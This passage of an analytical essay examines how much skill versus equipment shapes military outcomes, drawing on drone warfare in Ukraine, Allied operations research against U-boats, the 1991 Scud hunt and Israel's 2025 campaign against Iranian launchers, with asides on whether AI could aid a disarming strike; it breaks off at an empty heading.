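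He made a similar comparison for artillery. By his estimate, Ukrainian guns, using drones to find targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds fired. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First, so he sees a steady rise of roughly 0.05 a year rather than a sudden jump. The estimate assumes that the Ukrainian defence ministry's total for Russian casualties is correct and that artillery caused 85 per cent of them. If the ministry's total is 50 per cent too high, the figure falls to about five.

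According to Biddle, armies have kept the increase small by adapting, mainly through dispersion, cover and concealment. He also expects a defence's depth, reserves and will to fight to keep deciding whether attackers break through or bog down. Attackers broke through in France in 1940 and the Sinai in 1967, while the Iranian attacks on Basra in 1987 bogged down.

Others reached similar conclusions after drones had become more important. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) argues that neither side gained a decisive edge from drones because each kept countering the other's innovations. A War on the Rocks piece argued that drones mainly substitute for capabilities the two armies lack and have brought stalemate. In August 2026, an article in the US Army War College's War Room still rejected the word "revolutionary".

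The speeds in the table support Biddle more strongly than his own comparisons do. Ukraine's attack in 2023 was no faster than the fastest offensives of 2026, even though drones did not yet dominate the fighting. Rob Lee, an analyst who interviewed more than fifteen Ukrainian battalion and brigade commanders or their intelligence officers, says in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* that one commander credited artillery with 90 per cent of casualties in summer 2023 and drones with 80 per cent later. Mines, trenches and artillery had therefore slowed attacks to walking pace or much slower before drones caused most casualties.

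Drones seem to have changed the number of casualties an attacker takes more than the speed of its advance. In Operation Michael the Germans had about 77 casualties for each square kilometre they took. On the figures above, Russia had about 350 for each square kilometre it took in November 2026, before subtracting the ground it lost. The comparison is rough because the Russian total includes soldiers hit while defending, but a rate four or five times higher is hard to describe as a continuation of the past. Biddle's tank and artillery figures end in August 2023, before most of this increase.

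### The case that hiding has failed

Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, makes the fullest case for the opposing view in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. He argues that the battlefield now offers "near-perfect visibility". Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into one shared picture, and a crew can sometimes strike within seconds of a sighting. A large formation therefore comes under attack before it has finished assembling. Controlling the air with ordinary aircraft no longer protects it either, because small drones can still fly a few hundred metres above the ground.

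CSIS describes a "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometres wide in which any movement is dangerous. The zone's width matters as much as the accuracy of the weapons. In an invented example where drones hit one soldier in ten on each kilometre, 12 out of 100 soldiers would get across 20 kilometres, but only one or two would get across 40. If better tactics halved the risk on each kilometre, 36 would get across 20 kilometres and 13 would get across 40. In this example, skill triples the number who survive a 20-kilometre crossing, but the defender can cancel that gain by doubling the reach of its drones.

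The tactics that reduce risk also conflict with each other. In 1918 a small group could hide in a ditch until the machine gun turned elsewhere. According to an argument published in Small Wars Journal, a dispersed team now gives drone crews more chances to strike because it spends hours in the open. Six soldiers 400 metres from the nearest friendly unit also have nobody to provide suppressive fire or jam the drones for them. On this view, dispersion now mostly spreads out the deaths instead of preventing them as it used to.

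But Russian soldiers still get through. In Hvylya's interview *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*, Kofman describes men with about two weeks of training who walk forward alone or in pairs while a drone pilot guides them. If one gets past the Ukrainian positions, others follow the same path until enough have gathered in the rear. More than a third of the ground Russia captured in November 2026 lay in areas its soldiers had already infiltrated. Concealment is still possible, but it has become very unreliable for individuals and nearly impossible for a battalion.

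Kofman's description raises another problem for Biddle's theory. Kofman says Ukraine no longer has cohesive lines and that most of the fighting is between the two sides' drone units. By the standards Biddle applied to Kharkiv in 2022, a defence with so few soldiers should be easy to break, but Russia has attacked it for two years with more soldiers and has not broken it. Either drones now do what depth and reserves used to do, or the theory is incomplete.

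Biddle's arguments offer a good answer, though he made them before the problem arose. Depth matters because it forces attackers to keep crossing dangerous ground, whether an infantry company or a drone crew makes it dangerous. A drone crew can also act as a reserve, since it can switch to another sector far faster than a battalion can drive there. Accepting this answer preserves the theory's logic but means conceding much of the point, because the defender now gets depth by buying drones and training pilots and no longer needs infantry skilled in elastic defence.

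CSIS attributes Russian casualties partly to poor training, low morale and a failure to combine arms. Russian headquarters send small groups forward to draw fire so that artillery and drones can attack whoever shoots. An army that used its infantry less wastefully would probably lose fewer of them, but no skilled army has attacked a front like this. The closest case is Ukraine's attack near Oleksandrivka in 2026, which advanced 12 kilometres in about four months. That was the same speed as Russia's best offensive, though Ukraine seems to have suffered far fewer casualties overall.

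### Production and hit rates

If hiding fails, the side with more drones should win. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) uses Lanchester's laws to argue that cheap precise weapons restore the value of mass. A commander can now concentrate fire without concentrating soldiers, because many drones can attack one place while their pilots stay dispersed.

Ukrainian drone production has certainly grown. According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. In 2025 more than 500 companies made 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target through a video feed. Zagorodnyuk gives a lower figure for the same year, 4 million, even though it covers drones of all kinds, so the two counts can't both be right. Molloy also reports that Ukrainian forces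 used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, up from about 10,000 a month the year before. For 2026 there are only forecasts. Molloy thinks manufacturers could double their output if foreign funding continued, and might eventually reach 20 million a year.

Estimates of the share of casualties that drones cause vary widely. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* gives 60 to 80 per cent for 2025, Molloy gives 80 per cent, and the latest CSIS report gives over 90 per cent of Russian casualties. Lee warns that such percentages often have no clear source. They also leave out the part that other weapons play. A drone may kill a soldier who left a trench because artillery was hitting it, or who slowed down at a minefield. It seems safe to say that drones cause most casualties, but the difference between 70 and 90 per cent is probably smaller than the errors in the estimates.

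Biddle's figure of eight casualties per hundred artillery rounds can be compared with the lethality of drones. If Russia lost 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month in early 2026, drones caused 80 per cent of those casualties, and Ukraine still used 200,000 drones a month, then a hundred drones caused about 12 to 14 casualties. This is higher than the artillery figure but of the same order of magnitude. Ukraine probably used more drones in 2026 than in 2025, which would lower the drone figure, and many drones attack vehicles and equipment. Even so, drones seem to dominate as much because of their number and range as because of any great advantage per shot.

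Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukrainian sources usually put the effectiveness of FPV drones at 20 to 50 per cent, with wide differences between units and sectors. Since everyone flies similar aircraft, these differences must come partly from the skill of the pilots and planners and partly from how much jamming they face. On average, a crew needs two drones per hit at 50 per cent effectiveness and five at 20 per cent.

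Artificial intelligence should raise these rates, because onboard software can finish an attack after jamming cuts the pilot's connection. CSIS describes the Hornet, a $6,000 drone that can fly up to 150 kilometres. Its software picks out targets in live video, rejects decoys by their shape, surface and heat, and steers the drone through the last part of its flight. Trustworthy hit rates for such drones are much harder to find than descriptions. Zagorodnyuk, who has every reason to be enthusiastic, wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous weapons were still immature and often disappointed in combat.

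Perfect guidance would be equivalent to having only two to five times as many ordinary drones, because it could do no more than reduce the number needed for each hit to one. By comparison, Ukraine multiplied its drone production by 900 in three years. Software that noticed targets human operators had missed could add more than better aim, and that task is closer to what an AI would have to do in a search for hidden missile launchers.

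### How long an advantage lasts

Many gains in this war came from new equipment, and the other side usually found a way to counter it within about a year. In June 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a launcher for long-range rockets that steer by satellite signals. Biddle reports that by August 2023 the Russians were routinely jamming those signals and had greatly reduced the rockets' accuracy. Ukrainian crews couldn't have made the same gains with their existing rockets, and their skill didn't stop Russian jamming from reducing those gains.

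Radio control of drones went through several such rounds. In 2023 most FPV drones used two frequency bands, so a jammer needed to cover only those. Crews could also tune a receiver to the enemy pilot's video and see where the drone was heading. Over the next two years designers switched to digital video that hops between frequencies and spread control signals from 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and there were never enough jammers to cover the whole range. Molloy's interviewees say this took new circuit boards as well as new software, so even a gain that looks like cleverness needed new parts.

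Both sides then connected some drones to their pilots by glass fibre, so radio jammers could not affect them. According to Wiggins (2026), the Russians pack explosives into the hollow core of the spool, while the Ukrainians use the space for electronics. Russia had been slower to adopt small drones, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*, but it made fibre-optic ones in large numbers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* describes how Russia was using them to threaten every road into Pokrovsk by July 2025. Ukraine began hanging nets over the roads. Russia took the city about six months later, so in this case an adaptation did help to gain ground, though the advance as a whole averaged 70 metres a day.

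Some responses needed hardly any new equipment. In 2025 both armies tried attacking on motorcycles. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the Drone Line* (2025) explains that one drone can stop an armoured carrier with eight soldiers inside, but defenders need at least four drones to stop the same eight on four motorcycles. At the hit rates above they would need 8 to 20. Motorcycles therefore make better use of scarce resources, but a defender who receives thousands more drones a month can simply use more of them. Infiltration on foot followed a similar course. It spared Russia the disasters of massed assault, but within about a year the army was suffering record casualties for almost no ground.

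The loss of a single service could also shift the balance quickly, without either army becoming more skilled. In early 2026 SpaceX limited Russian access to Starlink, its satellite internet service. CSIS thinks this probably worsened Russia's command problems and helped the counterattacks in which Ukraine retook around 400 square kilometres by mid-March. Other recent gains are too new to judge. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (October 2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukrainian ground robots broke into enemy positions and cleared the way for infantry.

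Zagorodnyuk concludes that the speed of adaptation is now a form of military power in itself. Ukrainian brigades repair and modify their own drones, talk directly to manufacturers and sometimes change a design within days. Russia works through the state, which is slower to change but can mass-produce a successful design. The advantage of adapting quickly also shrinks as others learn. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) warns that Russia belongs to a bloc whose members all learn from one another.

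Adaptation involves both judgment and assets. Someone has to decide which change to make, and a better mind might decide sooner, but the result is usually a different drone, a different radio or a longer minefield. An AI that sped up this cycle would therefore be improving the assets. It would also need the feedback Ukrainian engineers get every day on how their latest designs performed. A state planning a disarming strike would lack that feedback, because it could rehearse only against its own launchers.

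## Searching for U-boats with the same aircraft, used better

In a disarming strike, the attacker has to find its targets before it can hit them. The Allied hunt for German submarines, or U-boats, between 1941 and 1944 is a closer match to that problem than the front in Ukraine, where each side already knows roughly where the other is. U-boats of that period were essentially surface ships that could dive. They had to come up to run their diesel engines and recharge their batteries, and aircraft could find them when they did.

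The British and the Americans both asked scientists to study how well the hunt was going. The physicist Patrick Blackett joined Coastal Command, the RAF branch that patrolled the sea, as scientific adviser in March 1941, according to the chronology in the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). The work became known as operations research, the use of scientific methods to give commanders figures to base decisions on.

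Aircrews could not easily have done this for themselves. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, writes that early in the war a crew could finish its tour of duty without seeing a U-boat. HistoryNet quotes Philip Morse, who led the US Navy's research group, as saying that there was no such thing as an experienced anti-submarine crew. Only someone who read every attack report could compare the attacks.

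### Gains that needed little new equipment

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, which explode underwater at a depth set before take-off. According to Lancaster University, the usual setting at the start of the war was 100 or 150 feet. Planners based this on how deep a U-boat could dive between sighting the aircraft and the explosion. But a U-boat that had time to dive that deep also had time to turn, so the aircrew no longer knew where to aim. A U-boat still on the surface was much easier to hit, but a charge that exploded 100 feet below it did little damage.

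In *Attacks by Aircraft*, a chapter of their study of the campaign, the American analysts Charles Sternhell and Alan Thorndike sorted attacks by how far the U-boat had submerged. In 1942–43, American aircraft sank or damaged about 38 per cent of the U-boats they attacked fully surfaced. None of their 43 attacks on U-boats that had been under for more than 30 seconds succeeded. After a minute, a U-boat could be anywhere in an area of about 270,000 square feet, and one depth charge was lethal over about 7,600 square feet. Four charges would cover about 11 per cent of the area, even if the U-boat stayed shallow.

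Morse and Kimball (1951) describe in *Methods of Operations Research* how analysts settled the argument. By then squadrons had compromised on a setting of 50 feet. In half of all attacks, the U-boat was on the surface or still partly visible, and these were the attacks most likely to succeed. The analysts calculated that a setting of 25 feet would at least triple the average chance of success. Within a few months of the change, the success rate more than doubled.

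Some of that gain probably had other causes. In the second half of 1942, 3 per cent (which must have been one attack) of the 39 American attacks that still used a 50-foot depth setting sank or damaged a U-boat, compared with 11 per cent of all attacks. The overall rate rose to 25 per cent in the first seven months of 1943, but by then the share of attacks that caught a U-boat fully surfaced had risen from 10 to 35 per cent. Explosives also improved, and the historian Colin Baxter credits depth charges filled with the more powerful Torpex with finally giving Coastal Command a war-winning weapon.

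Inaccurate fuses also limited the gains from better decisions. American charges set for 25 feet exploded at about 40 on average, while British ones went off close to the right depth. Sternhell and Thorndike found that the American charges produced 47 to 65 per cent of the expected kills and the British ones 73 to 98 per cent.

Painting the aircraft white cost even less. U-boat prisoners said they seldom dived unless they had seen an aircraft, so U-boat lookouts were evidently spotting many aircraft first. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Paint It White*, an RAF officer asked Blackett what colour the aircraft were. Most were night bombers on loan, painted black to reflect less light from enemy searchlights. By day, though, an aircraft usually looks dark against the sky. Tests found that white paint reduced the average maximum sighting distance by a fifth.

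McCue estimated that a lookout would typically see a low-flying aircraft about two miles away. On that estimate, white paint let a crew flying at 150 knots approach unseen for about ten more seconds. This helped because a U-boat was nearly safe after half a minute underwater. But the tests measured only how visible the aircraft were, so we can't tell from them how many more U-boats the paint helped sink.

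Patrol planning offered larger gains. Morse and Kimball compared three neighbouring regions and found that aircraft in one of them were searching only a third as effectively as in the others. Crews there did three-quarters of their flying close to shore and less than 1 per cent far out, where an hour in the air produced ten times as many sightings. Most sightings still came from near the shore because most of the flying was there, so an officer who looked only at sightings might have made the problem worse by sending even more aircraft inshore.

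The analysts calculated that moving 2,000 flying hours a month outwards would roughly double the region's sightings if the U-boats didn't react. Planners moved some of the flying, but the U-boats responded by becoming more cautious, and the advantage of the outer zone over the inner one fell from about ten times to about three.

The most striking gain came from moving a detector that had seemed useless. The magnetic airborne detector could sense a submerged submarine, but only within about 100 yards, and it searched between a fiftieth and a hundredth as fast as radar. Crews had spent thousands of fruitless hours using it over the North Atlantic. U-boats were entering the Mediterranean by drifting underwater on the current through the Strait of Gibraltar in daylight, where radar couldn't find them. Aircraft with the magnetic detector began patrolling the strait, and within two months they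 had found two U-boats, both of which were sunk. A third followed soon afterwards, and then no U-boat attempted the passage for more than six months. The move took a good idea but very little information, because any map showed that the U-boats had to go through the strait.

Larger convoys made better use of their escort ships. In attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942, Morse and Kimball found that the number of merchant ships sunk didn't depend on how many were in the convoy. It rose in proportion to the number of U-boats attacking and fell roughly in proportion to the number of escorts. More U-boats were sunk when there were more escorts. If 50 ships lose as many as 25 would, each ship in the larger convoy is half as likely to sink, a benefit that losses per attack don't show.

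Suppose two convoys, each with six escorts, each lose four ships to a pack of U-boats. If they sail as one convoy with twelve escorts and meet one pack of the same size, the formula predicts that they lose two ships in total instead of eight. This assumes that a larger convoy is no easier to find and doesn't attract a larger pack. A larger convoy also needs fewer escorts per ship, because escorts guard its edge, and a convoy with four times as many ships has an edge only about twice as long.

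The authorities increased the size of convoys. Morse and Kimball say the gain was much greater than predicted, because the Germans were losing too many U-boats in attacks on North Atlantic convoys and went elsewhere, but Morse and Kimball give no figure for the gain. By McCue's count, the number of U-boats sunk for each convoyed ship lost rose from about 0.2 in January 1942 to about 0.8 in January 1944. That rise also reflects better radar, more escorts and longer-range aircraft, which could not reach all of the mid-Atlantic until late 1943, so these totals can't show how much of it was due to convoy size.

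The analysts did more than calculate. A Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book on Blackett quotes his view that the research groups usually found the vital problems themselves instead of receiving them from the military staffs. The review adds that the British noticed the pattern in convoy losses before they had a theory to explain it.

### Radar, codebreaking and the German replies

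New equipment mattered most in the Bay of Biscay, off western France, which U-boats had to cross to reach the Atlantic from their French bases. British aircraft patrolled the Bay to catch them on the surface. To judge the patrols fairly, analysts divided sightings by the hours flown and by the density of U-boats in the Bay. This gave the sweep rate, the area a perfect searcher would have to cover each hour to see as many U-boats. The table applies this method to McCue's monthly figures, with U-boat numbers from German records.

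| Month | What had recently changed | Hours flown | Sightings | Average U-boats in the Bay | Square miles swept per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1942 | British could no longer read U-boat messages | 500 | 3 | 4.5 | 173 |
| June 1942 | Night patrols with radar and searchlights | 2,600 | 26 | 5.2 | 249 |
| December 1942 | U-boats carried radar receivers | 3,400 | 14 | 9.1 | 59 |
| May 1943 | Aircraft carried 10-centimetre radar | 5,350 | 98 | 11.4 | 210 |
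| August 1943 | U-boats stayed under as much as possible | 7,000 | 7 | 5.5 | 24 |
| December 1943 | U-boats had receivers for the new radar | 6,000 | 15 | 8.9 | 36 |

Radar could find a surfaced U-boat at night but lost it in the last mile of the approach. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh, working outside official channels, solved this by mounting a searchlight under the aircraft. The Germans responded within months with Metox, a French receiver that picked up the radar's signal. Metox had the longer range because it needed only the outward signal, while the radar relied on an echo that weakened again on the way back. McCue estimates that Metox could detect a radar from about 15 miles away, when the radar could find a U-boat from about 5.

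Early in 1943 the British switched to centimetric radar, whose 10-centimetre wavelength Metox could not detect. Aircraft sank 24 U-boats in the Bay between May and July, more than half of the 44 they sank there in the two years to January 1944. But in April Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had ordered crews to cross on the surface by day and shoot back at aircraft, and their guns were not good enough. The order made the U-boats easier to sink, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the new radar.

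Dönitz then told the crews to stay submerged as much as possible. This needed no equipment, and McCue finds that it had the most lasting effect of any German change. By October a new receiver, Naxos, could detect the British radar. Wartime analysts estimated that aircraft then made only 46 of the 149 sightings they would otherwise have made. British scientists had expected such a receiver and trained crews to keep the radar beam moving or turn down its power as they closed in, so that the U-boat would not know it had been found.

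The Germans could have responded much sooner. They recovered a 10-centimetre radar from a crashed bomber almost as soon as the British began using it, but took about six months to connect it with their U-boat losses. Meanwhile they suspected infrared detectors and emissions from their own receivers. A better German staff would have shortened the British advantage without any new sensor.

Seasons could have produced a similar pattern, because the British tended to introduce equipment in spring, when the days were getting longer, and the Germans tended to respond in autumn. McCue adjusted for this and found that the sweep rate still rose after British changes and fell after German ones. Hours of daylight explained only 14 per cent of the variation in the sweep rate.

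The effect of codebreaking is harder to assess. In January 1942 the British could read U-boat radio messages encrypted with the Enigma machine, but in February the Germans changed the machine and locked them out for most of the year. With the same equipment, the aircraft's sweep rate was about 471 square miles an hour in January, nearly three times the February rate. McCue suggests that decrypted messages told planners where to send aircraft. He also suspects that the authorities gave their own analysts inflated counts of U-boats, so that the aircraft's success wouldn't reveal that the British were reading the messages.

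That evidence is thin, because it rests on five sightings in January and three in February. Even if the true rate had been the same in both months, January would have had at least five of the eight sightings about one time in seven. McCue points to better evidence from 1943, when the Allies used decrypts to find and sink the tanker submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea. Each tanker cruise kept about ten U-boats out for an extra month, and McCue argues that losing the tankers left Dönitz little choice but to withdraw from the North Atlantic that summer. The official British history, however, describes Enigma's contribution to these attacks as hard to assess and mainly indirect.

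Codebreaking was almost purely a matter of judgment, since it extracted U-boat locations from radio signals the Allies were already intercepting. But it also needed special machines, and the Germans could remove the advantage by changing their own cipher machines.

### The arithmetic of searching

Search coverage is the area searchers can sweep in the time available, divided by the area that must be searched. An aircraft that flies at 150 knots and finds everything within a mile on either side sweeps 3,000 square miles in ten hours. Thirteen such flights sweep 39,000 of the Bay's 130,000 square miles, a coverage of 0.3.

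If the flights never overlap, they find 30 per cent of the U-boats. Real flights overlap, and U-boats move into places the aircraft have already searched. To see the effect, imagine cutting the swept area into many small pieces and dropping them on the Bay like confetti. With coverage *c* and *n* pieces, each piece has a chance *c*/*n* of landing on a given U-boat. The chance that they all miss is (1 − *c*/*n*)*ⁿ*, which approaches *e*^(−*c*) as *n* grows. So

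probability of detection = 1 − *e*^(−*c*)

Wartime analysts called this the law of random search.

| Coverage | Found by searching without overlap | Found by random search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 39% |
| 1 | 100% | 63% |
| 2 | 100% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% |

At a coverage of 0.3, a perfectly coordinated search finds 30 per cent of the targets and an uncoordinated one finds 26 per cent. Coordination gains very little here because overlaps are rare when a searcher has far too few aircraft. It helps most at a coverage of exactly 1, where it raises the share found from 63 to 100 per cent, a factor of about 1.6.

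The real patrols were probably better organised than a random search. McCue modelled the Bay using the ranges of each side's equipment, and the random version of his model matched the records fairly well in most months. In July 1943, the busiest month, it predicted a search rate of 57 square miles an hour, but his monthly figures imply about 118, close to the 123 he calculated for search without overlap. The equipment ranges are rough estimates, so one month isn't enough to settle how well organised the patrols were.

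Knowing where to look is worth much more than avoiding overlap. Suppose that 80 per cent of the U-boats are in 20 per cent of the area, and the searcher knows which 20 per cent. If all the aircraft go there, coverage in that fifth rises from 0.3 to 1.5. Random search then finds 78 per cent of the U-boats there, or about 62 per cent of the total. Searching the whole area at random would take more than three times as many flying hours to find as many. It is right to send every aircraft to the crowded fifth because U-boats there are 16 times as dense as elsewhere, so the rest isn't worth searching until the crowded part has had a coverage of about 2.8.

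Avoiding overlap helps more once the searcher knows where to look. Without overlap, the aircraft could sweep the crowded fifth completely and find 80 per cent of the U-boats with a third of their effort to spare. Avoiding overlap raises the share of U-boats found by 4 percentage points when the aircraft are spread over the whole area, and by at least 18 when they concentrate on the crowded fifth.

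The convoy patrols show how much this knowledge can matter. Morse and Kimball estimated that in the second half of 1942, 100 flights to protect convoys under threat of attack saved about 30 ships, while 100 flights by the same aircraft spread over all convoys saved about 3, because only about a tenth of convoys were threatened at any time. Planners could send aircraft to the threatened convoys only if they knew which ones those were, and that depended on information about the U-boats as well as on how well the staff used it.

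### When the hider spreads out

Aiming the search helps only while targets are easier to find in some places than in others. If the U-boats in the example spread out evenly and the searcher keeps sending every aircraft to the same fifth of the area, it still finds 78 per cent of the U-boats there, but that is now only 16 per cent of the total. A searcher who notices the change can get back to 26 per cent by searching everywhere at random, or reach 30 per cent with perfect coordination, but can do no better because every square mile is now equally likely to hold a U-boat.

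Hiders can spread out in time too. U-boats in the Bay could surface by day, when aircrews saw them more easily, or at night. If every aircraft flew by day, surfacing in the dark would be safe. Allied analysts therefore recommended dividing the flying so that an hour on the surface was equally dangerous at any time. For June 1942, McCue's model puts about 61 per cent of the flying in daylight, which lasted over 16 hours. With the flying divided this way, neither side gains by changing its hours, and the number of sightings then depends on how many hours the aircraft can fly and how far they can see. The British were slow to adopt this division because only a few aircraft had the equipment to search at night in the summer of 1942.

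The U-boats could not spread out completely, because they had to leave port, cross the Bay and go where the convoys were, and those bound for the Mediterranean had to pass Gibraltar. A U-boat that crossed the Bay on the surface took about 30 hours. One that stayed submerged as much as possible spent only 13 hours on the surface but took 125 hours to cross. McCue concludes that the patrols did most of their good by keeping U-boats submerged, which took time they would have spent attacking ships. In August 1943 aircraft made only 7 sightings in 43 crossings, so by the random-search formula they saw about 15 per cent of the U-boats, but the patrols still slowed down the rest. Delay would be worth little in a disarming strike, because a missile submarine that is hiding can still fire.

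## Hunting mobile missile launchers in Iraq and Iran

Mobile missile launchers pose much the same problem as U-boats, because the searcher's best chance comes when the target has to show itself. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Coalition searched under very good conditions. It flew more than 100,000 sorties (flights by single aircraft) and lost only 38 aeroplanes, according to the Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992). But the department admitted in the same report that attacking mobile missiles had been "difficult and costly".

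The missiles were Scuds, a Soviet design that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly farther. Iraq fired them from trucks at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. They were too inaccurate to do much military damage, but *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND study, explains that Coalition leaders feared Israel would retaliate and Arab governments would then leave the Coalition.

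### Eighty claims and no confirmed kills

The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), part of a study the US Air Force commissioned after the war, lists about 1,460 Coalition strikes on Iraq's missile force. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites, or culverts and bridges where launchers might have hidden, and about 30 per cent hit factories and other facilities. Only 15 per cent, around 215 strikes, were aimed at what aircrews took for mobile launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives a larger total of 2,493 sorties, which probably includes the roughly 1,000 patrols that bombed something other than a Scud target.

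Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces on the ground claimed another nine to eleven. Iraq probably had between 28 and 36, so the aircrews alone claimed more than twice as many as existed. The Survey's analysts could not confirm any kills, though they thought the hunters might have destroyed a few launchers. At least 19 launchers survived the war, so if Iraq started with 36, at most 17 are missing. According to Time, Iraq told UN inspectors that it had scrapped the missing ones itself.

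Most of the targets the crews hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers on radar or infrared. UN inspectors later found that, even on the ground, they couldn't tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye from more than 25 yards away. On 30 January, American commanders showed reporters film of an F-15E fighter-bomber attacking what they said were at least three launchers, but analysts later thought the vehicles were probably fuel trucks.

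### Minutes and square miles

Soviet crews could take 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, and Coalition planners hoped to catch the Iraqis during a similar delay, but the Iraqis had cut the time to under half an hour. They also mostly avoided radio and radar emissions before a launch and fired more than 80 per cent of their missiles at night.

The launch was easy to see. One British soldier said the fireball was visible from thirty miles away. Aircrews therefore patrolled near the launch areas, hoping to reach a launcher before it got away. After time *t*, a launcher driving at speed *v* can be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* cites a Pentagon estimate that a launcher could be five miles away in ten minutes, which gives a search area of 78 square miles. Halving the delay to five minutes would cut the area by three-quarters, to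 about 20 square miles, while a delay of fifty minutes would increase it to nearly 2,000.

Patrolling crews saw Scud launches on 42 occasions but found the launcher well enough to drop a weapon on only eight. Iraq fired 88 missiles, so the patrols saw fewer than half of the launches, even if they never counted the same one twice. More aircraft on station or clearer weather might have raised that share. The crews' failure to find the launcher on the other 34 occasions had more to do with the aircraft's sensors and how long the aircraft took to arrive.

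A test before the war had pointed to the sensor problem. In late 1990, in a project called Touted Gleam, American crews flew at night against a real Scud launcher with the infrared sensors they would use in Iraq. Even with its exact coordinates, they described the launcher as "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was lying flat. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought that an experienced F-15E crew had a good chance of finding a launcher if it knew the position to within a kilometre or two. But during the war, crews managed an attack after only eight of the 42 sightings, which suggests that the board was too optimistic.

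British special forces entered western Iraq around 20 January, and American teams followed on 7 February, to search roughly 29,000 square miles of desert. At first the British had no agreed procedure for calling in aircraft and had to use an emergency radio channel. Commanders later improved the arrangements, but aircraft still took at least 50 minutes to attack after a team found a target.

### Which failures better judgment could have fixed

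Some of the mistakes could have been corrected without new equipment. Most of Iraq's mobile launchers had left their bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the bombing began. Intelligence analysts saw vehicles disappear a few at a time, but reported the changes piecemeal and with caveats. The air planners didn't realize that most of the force had dispersed, and on the first night they sent aircraft against fixed launch sites that Iraq never used. Aircrews' false claims then made the hunt look successful for much of the campaign.

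Even so, a planner who knew in September that the launchers had dispersed would not have known where they were. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) reports that before the war, analysts estimated the range of the modified missiles and mapped the places within 580 to 620 kilometres of likely targets. These areas proved correct, and by the end of the war's first week, analysts also knew that the Iraqis were using a small number of launch areas. But those areas were still too large for aircraft to search effectively.

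Narrowing the area also helps less than the random-search formula suggests, because the formula assumes that a searcher who passes over a target notices it. Over Iraq, crews could pass over a launcher and take it for an ordinary truck. Better judgment would have helped them only if the sensor images contained details they missed. Touted Gleam can't show whether the images contained such details, because it tested aircrews working at speed and not the best possible reading of the images.

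Analysts with more time interpreted the fuel-truck film more accurately, which suggests that it contained some useful detail. Software able to do the same in seconds might have prevented many wasted attacks. But correctly identifying a truck does not reveal where the launcher is, and analysis could not have produced pictures of places that no aircraft was watching.

Judgment could help more in guessing where a launcher would go next. Iraqi launches were apparently all near major roads. According to one British sergeant, someone who studied the roads could usually work out where a launcher would be after it fired. If a single road runs through the middle of the circle with a five-mile radius, the searchers have ten miles of road to check instead of 78 square miles of desert. Nobody recorded how often such guesses were right.

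Israeli officers complained that patrols flew above 15,000 feet and circled near the launch areas instead of over them. Flying lower would have given crews a better view but also brought them within range of more anti-aircraft guns.

### What happened to Iraq's rate of fire

Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. The hunt probably caused some of that fall by forcing crews to keep moving and hiding. But launches increased again in the fifth week, and Iraq fired about as many in the last eight days as it had in the second week. Iraq's highest daily total was 14, which the 19 launchers known to have survived could have fired. The launch record is therefore consistent with the hunt having destroyed no launchers.

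The Defense Intelligence Agency gave the hunt more credit. It noted that after the second week Iraq managed only four launches a week from the west, where the search was most intense, and that the west's share of all launches kept shrinking. According to the RAND study, after the first week Iraq fired about as often from the west, at Israel, as from the south, at the Arab states, though special forces never searched the south. This suggests the ground teams made little difference to the launch rate, whatever the aircraft achieved. The hunt did serve its political aim by helping persuade Israel to stay out of the war.

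### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and Iran responded with ballistic missiles and drones. Iran had built underground bases, often called missile cities, to shelter its missiles. According to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), Iran's air defences were too weak to protect these bases. Israeli aircraft attacked launchers as they came out and bombed the tunnel entrances, trapping many missiles inside. This eased the pressure on Israel's missile defences.

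CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes the campaign as combining intelligence, covert operations and conventional forces. Unlike the Coalition in 1991, the attackers had a good idea of where many launchers would appear, but they still couldn't reach all of them. A week into the war, Ynet's *Beyond interception* reported that mobile launchers and underground sites were limiting the campaign's results.

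Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel had destroyed more than half of Iran's launchers, and Israeli officers put the figure at about two-thirds. Atashjameh (2025), in *Ballistic Missile Launchers*, doubts that such losses matter for long. Iran builds many of its launchers on ordinary truck chassis, with parts made at different sites, so it can replace them quickly.

Israel's estimate eight months later that Iran had 470 launchers gives some support to this. If Iran had also started with about 470 in June 2025 and lost two-thirds of them, it would have had to build, repair or dig out more than 300 in the meantime, or nearly 40 a month. Iran may have done so, or Israel's claim that two-thirds were lost may have been too high. Nobody outside the two governments can tell how much of the difference is due to each.

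### Forty days in 2026

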